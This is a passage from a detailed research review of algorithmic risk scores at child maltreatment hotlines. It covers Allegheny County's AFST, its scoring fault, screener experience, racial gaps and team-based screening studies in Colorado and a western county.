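The trials in Wisconsin and Utah compared decisions made with and without a score. After the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the AFST in August 2016, a software fault often caused wrong scores to appear on the screen. This let researchers make a rarer kind of comparison and check whether the hotline's call workers, or screeners, followed the wrong scores.

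### From the call to the decision

The screener records the caller's report and then consults a supervisor about whether to investigate, according to *Allegheny County Office of Children, Youth, and Families*, an entry in PA 211's directory of local services. Callers can stay anonymous. If a child is unsafe, the county sends a caseworker within two hours.

Screeners can look up the family in county records, and the AFST draws on the county's Data Warehouse. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, including records of mental health care, drug treatment, jail time, public benefits and schooling.

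Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when someone alleges physical or sexual abuse. It lets the county decide whether to investigate other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which make up about four in five reports, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The AFST can change screeners' decisions only on these discretionary reports.

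Screeners see the score on a picture of a thermometer, and the screen should also show a "mandatory screen-in" label when a child's removal score is 18 or higher. The county does not give the score to the investigators who visit the home, so that it won't bias them. Researchers can therefore check a screener's judgment against the decision to offer services to the family, which an investigator makes without having seen the score.

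Screeners were unenthusiastic about the thermometer display. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a process evaluation by the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates, found that 38% had no opinion of it. Of those who did, 70% thought it helped to a limited degree or not at all. Several screeners complained that the score took a long time to load.

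### What changed after launch

Screeners' decisions still changed. In a longer 2022 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared 12,680 discretionary reports from the 19 months before launch with 10,946 from the 17 months after it. They recalculated the score each report should have had and grouped the reports by whether they qualified for the mandatory label.

| Correct removal score | Screened in before launch | Screened in after launch |
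|---|---|---|
| 18 or higher | 65% | 77% |
| Below 18 | 61% | 49% |

Before launch, screeners investigated the two groups at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the rates were 28 percentage points apart. The total number of investigations changed much less, probably because the county can conduct only so many.

Several checks make causes of the shift other than the tool less likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the rate for the highest-scoring reports jumped the month the tool launched, and they knew of no change in county policy or in the mix of calls at that time. The later paper found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016. The pattern also held among screeners who had handled at least 500 reports in each period, so staff turnover does not explain it.

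The extra investigations of high-scoring families seem to have been worthwhile. The share of investigated reports that led to services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led the county to reopen an old case rose from 11% to 16%. But because of the selective labels problem, we can't tell from these figures whether the reports that screeners closed after launch included more children in danger.

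### A fault that separated the score from the record

It is normally hard to tell whether a screener is following the score or the facts behind it. A family with a long history of welfare cases will have a high score, and a screener who never looks at the score might still investigate because of that history.

When the tool queried the county's databases during a call, some queries wrongly returned zero. The resulting errors help distinguish screeners who relied on the score from those who read the records. Suppose two reports each display a score of 13. The first family's score is correct, but the second family should have an 18 and the model counted none of its earlier welfare cases. A screener who relies on the score will treat the two families alike, while one who reads the records will be more worried about the second.

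Errors were common, though most were small. According to the 2022 paper, the displayed score was exactly right for 22% of reports, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. The "mandatory screen-in" label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that qualified for it, or 69%. A separate problem caused newborns' scores to show as 0 for the first four months.

"Right" here means the score the model would have given with the proper inputs, which may still be a bad forecast for a particular child. The recalculated score can also include facts that emerged after the call, such as when a different adult was identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered the new fact, the decision to investigate could have caused the higher recalculated score, making screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these later changes to matter less than the database fault.

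### Scores that were too low

The 2020 paper gives the clearest picture of what screeners did. The table covers reports that displayed a score from 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Screened in | Accepted for services, if investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Right or too high | About 30% | 15% |

When reports had similar displayed scores, screeners were about twice as likely to send a report for investigation if its score was too low. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then found far more of these families in need of services. Screeners also sent around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores for investigation, but very few of the reports whose correct score was that low.

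This is strong evidence that screeners avoided errors of omission, meaning that they did not close a report merely because the tool raised no alarm. It doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault, because screeners who relied on the call and the records and gave the score little weight would produce the same figures.

The 2022 paper compares reports with the same *correct* score. After accounting for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. This is probably because the fault did not affect families at random, rather than because a lower number made screeners more worried. Replacing a count with zero can only change the score of a family whose true count was above zero, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they could partly predict the size of the error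 from other facts about the report. Families with understated scores were probably in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

The fault created a natural experiment, but researchers can't use it to estimate how much a wrong score changes a typical decision, because the reports with wrong scores were different to begin with. They can still use it to show that screeners did not decide by the displayed score alone. If screeners had, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever else was in the file.

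Scores that were too high did little visible harm. Screeners were slightly more likely to send reports with inflated scores for investigation than other reports whose correct score was the same, but those investigations led to services at least as often.

### When the label was wrong

The mandatory label is the closest the AFST comes to making a recommendation, and screeners and their supervisors often overrode it. In the 2020 paper's data, they investigated 66% of the reports that displayed the label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that staff could spot a wrong label even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval.

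The later paper counts only 41 reports with a mistaken label, too few for a difference of nine points to mean much. It also compares them with reports that had similar correct scores and no label. This comparison suggests that mistaken labels did influence screeners, who were more likely to investigate when the label appeared by mistake. Those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result is statistically significant by the paper's own standard. Both papers could be right, since a mistaken label may make staff more likely to investigate, but by less than a correct label does.

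If the push is real, the approval rule is a likely cause, because it makes agreeing with the label easier than overriding it. The push may lead to some needless investigations, which can frighten a family even when no further action follows.

Reports that qualified for the label were investigated at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. This does not establish that the label had no effect, because most of the reports that lacked it also had understated scores and were riskier in ways the model missed.

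### Why screeners could compensate

The most plausible explanation is that screeners could still open the records. The fault affected the query that supplied the model's data but left the records intact, so a screener who looked up the family would find the earlier cases that the model had counted as zero. Screeners also had information from the call, which the model never used. Bail judges who decide in a few minutes from a printed summary have less chance to catch such an error.

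De-Arteaga and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting raw records, and the researchers wondered whether later recruits would do as well. The AFST also gave no reasons for its score. If it had listed "earlier welfare cases: 0", a screener might have spotted the mistake, or might have accepted the figure without checking.

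These explanations are informed guesses, partly based on conversations with county staff. Every screener had access to the records, so there was no group without access to compare them with.

### The county's impact evaluations

After a competitive tender, the county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University to evaluate the AFST independently. His first evaluation, written with Lea Prince and published by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019), used interrupted time series, the method Stevenson used in Kentucky. It examined accuracy, workload, racial and age disparities, and consistency between screeners. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to close a report counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. A second report is a weak sign of a mistake, because a neighbour may call again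 about a safe child, and a child in danger may go unreported. The evaluation covered the tool's first version, so some of the scores it assessed were wrong.

The county introduced a second version of its screening tool in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Later versions predict only removal from home. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the department explains that it dropped the model that predicted further reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

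Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation, from 2023, followed children for six months. It compared about 31,000 children reported before launch with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Reports that the law requires the county to investigate served as a rough control group, because the AFST played no part in the decision to investigate them.

The chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points overall. It fell for low-scoring children and rose substantially for high-scoring ones, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Further reports became less common among children in discretionary cases, except those at the highest risk, but more common in the control group. Removals from home also fell, though the control group had a smaller and statistically uncertain fall.

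The share of investigated children who received services fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% in the control group, so the likely cause was some other change in county policy. Without the control group, the drop might have suggested that screeners were now sending investigators to the wrong homes.

The comparison can't account for every such change. The two periods are more than three years apart, the county revised the tool in between, and most of the later period fell during the pandemic. The mandatory investigations also concern different kinds of harm from the discretionary ones, so the two could have diverged even without the AFST. The evaluation is better evidence about the combined effect of the tool and its accompanying policies than about the effect of the score alone.

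### Two comparisons behind the racial gap

Studies of the AFST appear to contradict each other about race. Some compare screeners' decisions with the tool to decisions made before it existed, while others compare them to what the tool would have decided alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 paper does both. For the second comparison, it assumes that the county would have investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores and kept the total number of investigations the same.

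| Who decides | Reports that include a Black child, screened in | Other reports, screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

By these figures, the tool left the existing gap unchanged, but automatically following its scores would have widened it considerably. Screeners responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race. However, the 15-point figure comes from the faulty displayed scores, so a tool that worked properly might have produced a different gap.

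In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) also compared screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided, over four years of screening. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the tool alone, but was 9% under the screeners' decisions. In interviews, screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm handled badly. This fits the evidence from the glitch, although people's accounts of their own reasoning can't establish how they narrowed the gap.

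Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) instead measured the change in the gap relative to its original size. According to the county's 2024 summary of the research, they found that the gap shrank by 46% for investigations, 91% for opened cases and 73% for removals within three months. In their second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince made a similar comparison and estimated reductions of 32% for investigations, 92% for opened cases and 100% for removals within six months. The county describes the agreement between the two studies as striking, but only the result for opened cases is statistically significant in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation, so the evidence that the gap in removals disappeared is weak.

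Cheng's and Rittenhouse's findings are compatible, because screeners with the tool could have a smaller gap than they had before it and a smaller one than the tool would have alone. Rittenhouse and De-Arteaga both looked at what happened after launch but reached different answers on investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues had only 17 months of data after launch and counted reports rather than children. Their estimate of the change is imprecise enough to allow for some narrowing.

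These gaps don't show which decisions were right. A county could close them by investigating more white families who don't need help, or by overlooking Black children who need it.

Two of the three authors on the Rittenhouse paper helped build the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development team and Emily Putnam-Hornstein was a member, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Their involvement is a reason to want outsiders to replicate the result, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The county doesn't list Chouldechova as a developer, but she wrote a 2018 study of the tool with Vaithianathan and others.

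### Still in use, and still in dispute

As of October 2026, the county's page describes the AFST as part of its current screening. It says the score estimates a child's chance of "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from home, which also depends on what caseworkers and courts decide.

The main legal dispute is about disability. The Associated Press (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the AFST in autumn 2022, after Justice Department lawyers urged them to. One complaint concerned Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with disabilities whose baby the county had placed in foster care. Their lawyer alleged unlawful discrimination, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union found that a record of using county mental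 health or other behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score, ABC 17 News reported. A child whose parent sought treatment could thus score higher than one whose parent had the same illness but did not seek it.

The Justice Department does not appear to have published any findings. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) described the inquiry as still open in July 2026, but this comes from an advocacy newsletter and no official statement confirms it. The Hackneys also sued the county and six of its staff in 2024, and a federal judge has allowed the case to proceed (WPXI, *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*). The suit alleges that the staff conspired to take away the couple's parental rights because of their disabilities, so a ruling may not settle whether the tool itself discriminates.

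## Allegheny County: experienced and new screeners compared

De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether screeners hired after the AFST's launch would handle wrong scores as well as longer-serving screeners did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the two groups and is the most direct test of whether experience changes how people use a risk score at a child welfare hotline. A different Cheng led the 2022 study of how screeners reduced racial disparities.

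### Three groups of screeners

The data cover December 2016 to December 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova left out the first four months after launch, when the AFST could not score a report if the county had no earlier information about the children. They also left out reports where screeners had no choice, such as abuse allegations that the county must investigate and reports about families already under investigation. The county investigated 42% of the remaining 28,736 reports.

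They divided the 76 screeners into three groups:

- Senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it.
- Junior screeners started work after the launch and had handled at least 300 reports.
- Temporary screeners were everyone else. The county hires temporary staff to help with the caseload, but this definition would also include a long-serving screener who left soon after the launch.

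The average displayed score was 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two groups, so by the tool's measure their cases were about equally risky. But supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners, and the score may not capture complexity.

### What the regression holds constant

To compare the groups, the researchers used a linear regression:

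*Y* = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*Junior* + β₃*Temp* + β₄(*Junior* × *S*) + β₅(*Temp* × *S*) + θ*X* + γ + ω + ε

*Y* is 1 if the report was screened in for investigation and 0 if it was screened out, and *S* is the displayed score. *Junior* is 1 if a junior screener handled the report and 0 otherwise, and *Temp* works the same way, so senior screeners are the baseline. β₁ is how much each extra point of score adds to the chance that a senior screener's report is screened in. β₄ is how much more or less a point adds for a junior screener. β₂ allows the overall screen-in rate to differ for junior screeners, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

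The remaining terms are controls:

- *X* describes the case: the number, age and gender of the alleged victims and perpetrators, the number and type of allegations, and whether the law required the caller to report. Without it, junior screeners might seem reluctant to investigate only because they received milder allegations. It also includes race, though leaving race out barely changed the results.
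- γ is the month. The rate of investigation varies with the school year and holidays, and this control stops a screener's working pattern from being mistaken for a habit of judgment.
- ω is the supervisor. Supervisors take part in the decision, so a junior screener might appear cautious only because of the person they work under.

These controls omit what the caller said beyond the coded allegations and how frightened the caller sounded. Adding *X* to the regression reduces β₁ from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. Some of the facts in *X* also go into the score, so the regression then attributes part of the score's apparent effect to them.

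### Junior screeners investigated fewer low-scoring families

The table gives the results with all the controls. The last three columns, calculated from the published estimates, show how each group's investigation rate differs from that of senior screeners at low, typical and high scores.

| Screeners | People | Reports | Added chance of investigation per score point | Gap at score 1 | Gap at score 13 | Gap at score 20 |
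|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 11,680 | 0.8 points | – | – | – |
| Junior | 16 | 9,803 | 1.1 points | −10 points | −6 points | −4 points |
| Temporary | 49 | 7,253 | 0.7 points | −3 points | −4 points | −5 points |

At a typical score, then, senior screeners sent about 6 more reports per 100 for investigation than junior screeners did. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the estimates and the abstract are clear.)

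Junior screeners' decisions also tracked the score more closely. Raising the score from 5 to 15 adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of an investigation with a senior screener and about 11 with a junior one. Junior screeners investigated fewer families than senior screeners at every score, but the gap narrowed as the score rose, as the table shows.

The difference in tracking is small, an estimated 0.31 percentage points per score point, and anything from almost zero to about 0.6 would fit the data. The study has nearly 29,000 reports, but it compares 11 screeners with 16 others, and standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty with so few people.

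Temporary screeners handled only about 150 reports each during the study, yet their decisions tracked the score no more closely than those of senior screeners, and significantly less closely than those of junior screeners. Inexperience alone therefore doesn't explain reliance on the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners trusted their own judgment while temporary screeners encountered the tool too rarely to incorporate it into their decisions, but they could not test this.

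Confidence in the tool doesn't explain the pattern either. In the 2018 process evaluation published by Allegheny County Department of Human Services, half of the screeners said they were confident that the AFST could assess risk accurately, and part-time staff were slightly more likely to say so than full-time staff. If confidence made screeners follow the tool's scores closely, the temporary screeners should have been among those who followed them most closely.

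### Experience made no difference to handling wrong scores

The software fault lasted until February 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed and the correct score for reports up to July 2018, so they could test whether senior screeners were better at compensating for the errors. The table covers 12,981 reports without the "mandatory screen-in" label. It shows how much higher or lower the chance of an investigation was when the displayed score was wrong than when the same score was correct.

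| Screeners | Displayed score too low | Displayed score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | +13.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Junior | +14.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Temporary | +14.0 points | −1.5 points |

All three groups were much more likely to investigate when the score was too low, and the increase was almost the same for each group. The margin of error on the difference between senior and junior screeners is roughly 5 points, so experience is unlikely to give a large advantage. When the score was too high, none of the figures is distinguishable from zero.

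This answers De-Arteaga and colleagues' question, at least for the first two years. Screeners who had never done the job without the tool were not noticeably worse at disregarding a score that was too low. This is also evidence against the idea that junior screeners relied more heavily on the score, because an understated score should then have misled them more than it misled senior screeners.

The one hint that experience helped comes from the 1,494 reports with the mandatory label. Among these, an overstated score made an investigation 5 percentage points less likely if a senior screener had handled the report, and had no clear effect for the other groups of screeners. Senior screeners may have been better at persuading a supervisor that the label was unwarranted. But the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

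### Race did not change the pattern

While the software fault lasted, reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same displayed score. Most of this gap disappears once the researchers account for the fault. It overstated the scores of white families more often than those of Black families, so two families with the same displayed score often had different correct scores if one was white and the other Black.

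After the county fixed the fault, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points. It fell to 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers controlled for month, supervisor and case characteristics.

Those controls can hide part of the gap as well as explain it. Homelessness was among the ten most common allegations about Black children but not about white children, and the county investigated over 60% of such reports. A regression that holds the type of allegation constant does not count this as a racial difference, even though it leads to more investigations of Black families. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that they may underestimate the effect of race.

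Senior and junior screeners did not differ significantly in how race was related to their decisions. After the repair, and with all the controls, junior screeners were 1.6 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it concerned a Black child, and senior screeners were 1.6 points less likely. The earlier data show a difference in the same direction. Chance could explain either result, but a larger study should check whether the difference is real.

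### What closer tracking could mean

Cheng and Chouldechova say that their results are consistent with junior screeners relying slightly more on the AFST. Several other explanations also fit the results.

Junior screeners may have been more reluctant than senior ones to open investigations. If that reluctance lowered their odds of investigating by the same proportion at every score, it would not change how much each extra point multiplied those odds. When the researchers repeated the analysis using odds, junior screeners' decisions still tracked the score more closely. Each extra point multiplied the odds of an investigation by 1.05 for senior screeners and 1.08 for junior ones. General reluctance is therefore not enough to explain the difference, although reluctance that applied mainly to vague or minor allegations still could.

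*The mandatory label.* The rule requiring approval to override the label could have made junior and senior screeners' investigation rates more similar at the top of the scale, even if both groups gave the score equal weight. The data don't support this explanation. When the displayed score was correct, junior screeners' rate of investigation was 11 points lower than senior screeners' among reports with the label and 7 points lower among reports without it. But the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the data don't rule the explanation out.

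Timing is a more serious problem. With the same controls, each score point added about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an investigation before August 2018 and 1.9 after the repair in February 2019. Junior screeners joined after the launch, some perhaps well after it, so a larger share of their reports may date from the later period. If half of the junior screeners' reports came after the repair, compared with 27% of the senior screeners', that alone would produce the entire reported difference of about 0.3 percentage points per score point. The control for month doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for how many investigations the county opened in a month, not for how closely they followed the score. The researchers do not say when each junior screener started, and they do not report the comparison separately for the months after the repair.

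The jump from 0.6 to 1.9 may have occurred even if screeners paid no more attention to the score. They did not know that the earlier scores were faulty. A corrected score is closer to what a careful person would conclude from the family's records, so decisions can track it more closely for that reason alone. The new version of the model in December 2018 also makes the cause of the jump harder to isolate.

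Senior screeners had learned to decide from the call and the records, a habit newcomers did not have. Before the AFST, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases. A senior screener who kept some of that habit would investigate more low-scoring families than a newcomer, even if both gave the score the same attention. The habit could change, though, as screeners who worked through the launch did shift their decisions towards the score.

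The study counted screeners as senior only if they stayed for at least 300 reports after the launch, so its results could be biased by who left before then. If those who most disliked the tool left early, the remaining senior screeners would be unusually willing to use it, and the study would understate the effect of having learned without it. The study would overstate that effect if the people who stayed were unusually sure of their own judgment.

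### Data that would separate the explanations

The county already has some of the data needed to compare new and experienced screeners in the years when neither group could see a score. For its second impact evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services used the AFST to calculate scores for children reported before the tool existed, and its records go back to August 2013. The first row of this table uses Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates, and the other two rows are invented.

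| Added chance of investigation per score point | Experienced | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After launch | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Before launch, if newcomers always decide this way | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Before launch, if the tool affects newcomers more | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the second row is right, seeing the score doesn't explain the closer tracking. New screeners might pay more attention to a family's official history, which the score also reflects.

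The same records could show whether screeners who left after the launch had made different decisions from those who stayed. Cheng and Chouldechova also propose counting years of work with the AFST separately from years without it. Someone hired in September 2016 had three years' experience by the end of the study, all of it with the tool. If such a person's decisions tracked the score less closely over time, general experience would better explain the difference between experienced and new screeners. If they didn't, the difference may come from how screeners first learned the job.

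Past records can't fully distinguish screeners who relied on the score from those who reached the same conclusion because they had much of the same information. To separate the two, the county would have to hide the score on a random sample of calls and see whether junior screeners' decisions changed more than senior screeners' did. A less disruptive option would be to have screeners record their own judgment before they see the score, then measure how often those in each group change it.

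### When the people who learned without the tool leave

Cheng and Chouldechova are concerned about turnover, which is high in child welfare. As senior screeners leave, people who have only done the job with a score will replace them. If working with the score keeps these recruits from learning to weigh the records themselves, the office will gradually lose the ability to tell when the tool is wrong, even if no one's views or the rules change. The researchers advise agencies to plan their training to preserve this knowledge.

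The worry is reasonable, but the study offers only weak evidence for it. Junior screeners compensated for wrong scores as well as senior ones, but they worked in an office where senior screeners still handled four in ten reports and supervisors reviewed recommendations. A better test would be possible once most of the colleagues and supervisors who remember the old way of working have left.

The study also does not show that senior screeners' judgment is better. The researchers had no good measure of which children were being harmed, so they studied patterns in decisions, not the quality of those decisions. The extra investigations that senior screeners opened may have found children in danger, or troubled families who were coping. Experience also has limits as a safeguard. The software fault lasted two and a half years, and although senior screeners could open the correct records, no one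 answering calls knew that the scores were wrong.

The groups also differed in training. Before the launch, the county gave its screeners a three-hour session on what risk modelling is, how the AFST was built and how well it predicted. Junior screeners arrived later, and the study does not describe what training they received. Even the staff who attended may not have learned much. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which draws on interviews at the hotline, describes workers as having little or no chance to learn about the tool or how to use it well. Some workers reran the AFST with slightly different data to work out how it reached its scores, according to the county's 2024 research review. The interviewers have since begun to design training materials with the workers.

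The county has also changed what screeners see. By April 2024, if a report scored 18 or higher and involved a child under 16, the screen showed "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software defaulted to investigating. If a report scored 12 or lower and all the children were at least seven, the software defaulted to screening it out. Supervisors can still override these defaults and regularly do. New screeners now get less practice weighing a score against the records, because for many reports the screen shows no number and a decision is already filled in.

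### Later research at hotlines

Later studies have mostly looked at other features of the workforce. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an anonymous working paper from 2024 or later, examines workload at a hotline in an unnamed northeastern county from 2017 to 2022. The county is probably Allegheny, since the paper cites Allegheny's documentation as its partner's. The researchers counted a decision as a departure from the tool if a report scoring 15 or more was screened out or one scoring less than 15 was screened in. By that definition, 36% of decisions departed from the tool.

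When the county had 100 more open cases, the odds of an investigation were about 24% lower for otherwise similar reports. The researchers also describe a U-shaped pattern, in which departures from the tool are most common when the caseload is very low or very high. The increase at high caseloads is doubtful, because their rounded estimates put the bottom of the U between about 1,830 and 2,560 open cases, and the county never had more than 2,129.

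The workload analysis accounts for which screener handled each report but does not compare new and experienced staff. Workload still matters for that comparison because when experienced screeners leave, those who remain often have more work. If decisions change after many screeners leave, the cause could as easily be the heavier workload as the loss of experience.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which about 170 child protection workers made decisions in teams whose membership changed from day to day. The trial found that the tool reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it. In a team, a newcomer can hear an experienced colleague question the score before the team decides.

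## Child welfare teams: three field studies

In much of Colorado, a small team of caseworkers decides whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. Researchers have studied the effects of giving such teams a risk score in Douglas County, a second Colorado county and an unnamed large western county. In the second Colorado county, children seem to have had fewer hospital visits for injuries when the team could see the score. The other two studies found that the score changed few decisions.

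### A meeting instead of a phone call

In Allegheny County, the screener who took the call read the score and then consulted a supervisor. Where teams do the screening, a hotline worker only writes up the call. A team then meets, often the next morning, to read the write-up, look up the family's records and decide what to do. Colorado's caseworkers call this group a RED team, for "read, evaluate and direct".

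Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe how the western county screens reports. A hotline supervisor first sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police and removes calls that plainly don't allege abuse or neglect. Most of the rest go to a team of one supervisor and up to three caseworkers, which has an hour to screen up to four reports. Team members do this several times a month alongside their main jobs, signing up when their schedules allow, so team membership keeps changing.

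Team members can't ask the caller another question or hear how frightened the caller sounds. But several people look at the same records, and anyone who wants to close a worrying report has to persuade the others. They also all learn the score at the same time, usually because one person reads it out, and decide together how much weight to give it.

The three counties used similar tools. Each gave a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, based on old records and not the new allegation. None recommended a decision, so a team that closed a report with a score of 19 was not, strictly speaking, overriding a recommendation.

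### Douglas County's randomised trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published a randomised trial of Douglas County's tool in 2025. The county chose at random which team meetings could see the score. Grimon and Mills, who ran the trial in the second Colorado county, summarise an earlier version of the results as slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. With the score, teams were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

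The trial could not show whether children were better off, because the pandemic disrupted it and its method of randomisation made later outcomes hard to compare. Suppose each meeting has an even chance of seeing scores, and a family's first report goes to a meeting without them. If two more reports follow, there is a 75% chance that at least one later team will see a score. After a year or two, many families in the "no score" group have therefore had a score, which shrinks any difference between the groups. This matters less for the immediate decision, which can be compared directly between meetings with and without scores.

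### What the teams said about the scores

During the trial the county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings survived. Eiermann and colleagues analysed the transcripts, which cover 207 reports. Such evidence is rare, and most of what researchers know about how people use risk scores comes from records of decisions or from interviews afterwards.

Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, including about 3 going through the family's history, 4.5 reading the new report and 3 on a first discussion. By the end of that discussion they usually had a view. In meetings with access to the score, they were supposed to open it only then and consider it before making a final decision.

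When the score agreed with the team's view, someone remarked that it made sense and the team moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the teams. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team, unsure what to do about a complicated report, got no help from an 8. Treating an 8 as a medium risk was a misreading of the tool, because children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, compared with 35% for those with a score of 20. These percentages were on the same screen as the score, but no team discussed them.

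Teams discussed a score most when it conflicted with their own judgment, usually to explain why they thought the tool was wrong. They often objected to the weight it gave to a family's past. Caseworkers thought that a long file would inflate a score even if the county had already dealt with the old problems. One team used this argument to defend closing a report with a score of 19. Caseworkers also thought that a family with no file would score low however alarming the new report was. In one case, the records held little more than a drink-driving charge, but the new report described a recent divorce that might have led to heavier drinking.

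They also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, an allegation of sexual abuse or a very young child. The caseworkers gave little weight to drinking unless it put the child at risk, for instance when a parent drove drunk with the child in the car.

Other objections were about context. Teams trusted some callers more than others and tended to doubt adults going through a divorce. They justified closing four reports by saying that a social worker or drug counsellor was already involved with the family. In another case, they noted that the old allegations were about a biological parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight, while the new report was about a step-parent.

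Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did ignore the new report. Others were guesses. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. Everyone had attended three hours of training, yet some admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the score came from.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards investigating. In the first, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. A score of 16 led one member to bring up the child's cuts again. They might have been scratches, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, a team was about to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. The score was 20, and a caseworker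 uncomfortable with the decision persuaded the team to alert the colleagues handling the open report and propose a single investigation.

Two is a small number, but it is out of fewer than 207 reports, because only some of them went to teams with access to the score. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. If being filmed made the caseworkers more careful to consult the score, they may have ignored it even more at other meetings.

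The researchers also checked whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no relationship. But the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of investigation for a report with a score of 15 could have been anywhere from less than half to almost twice the odds for a report with a score of 5. Even if there was no relationship, the scores could still have influenced the teams, who might have investigated a different set of reports without them.

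The transcripts contain no sign that caseworkers resented the tool or saw it as a threat to their authority. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may be because caseworkers stay in their jobs for less time than judges and have a weaker position to defend. Because the transcripts show no hostility, the tool's lack of influence in Douglas County needs another explanation.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

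The western county launched its tool on 16 December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the effect of making the score available. Their data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child named in a report. The estimates of the score's effect use far fewer observations because the county's records often did not show which supervisor had led the meeting.

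The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of reports that teams screened in. The figures are calculated from the published estimates that control for the most other factors. The first column is based on about 22,800 observations and the second on about 6,800.

| Risk category | Score available | Team used the score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
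| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk reports and did not affect investigations of high-risk ones. Both columns are consistent with the reduction for low-risk reports, although the drop of 3.7 points for very-low-risk reports could be due to chance. In one sentence of their results section, they write that investigations of low-risk reports increased, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the abstract and the estimates.

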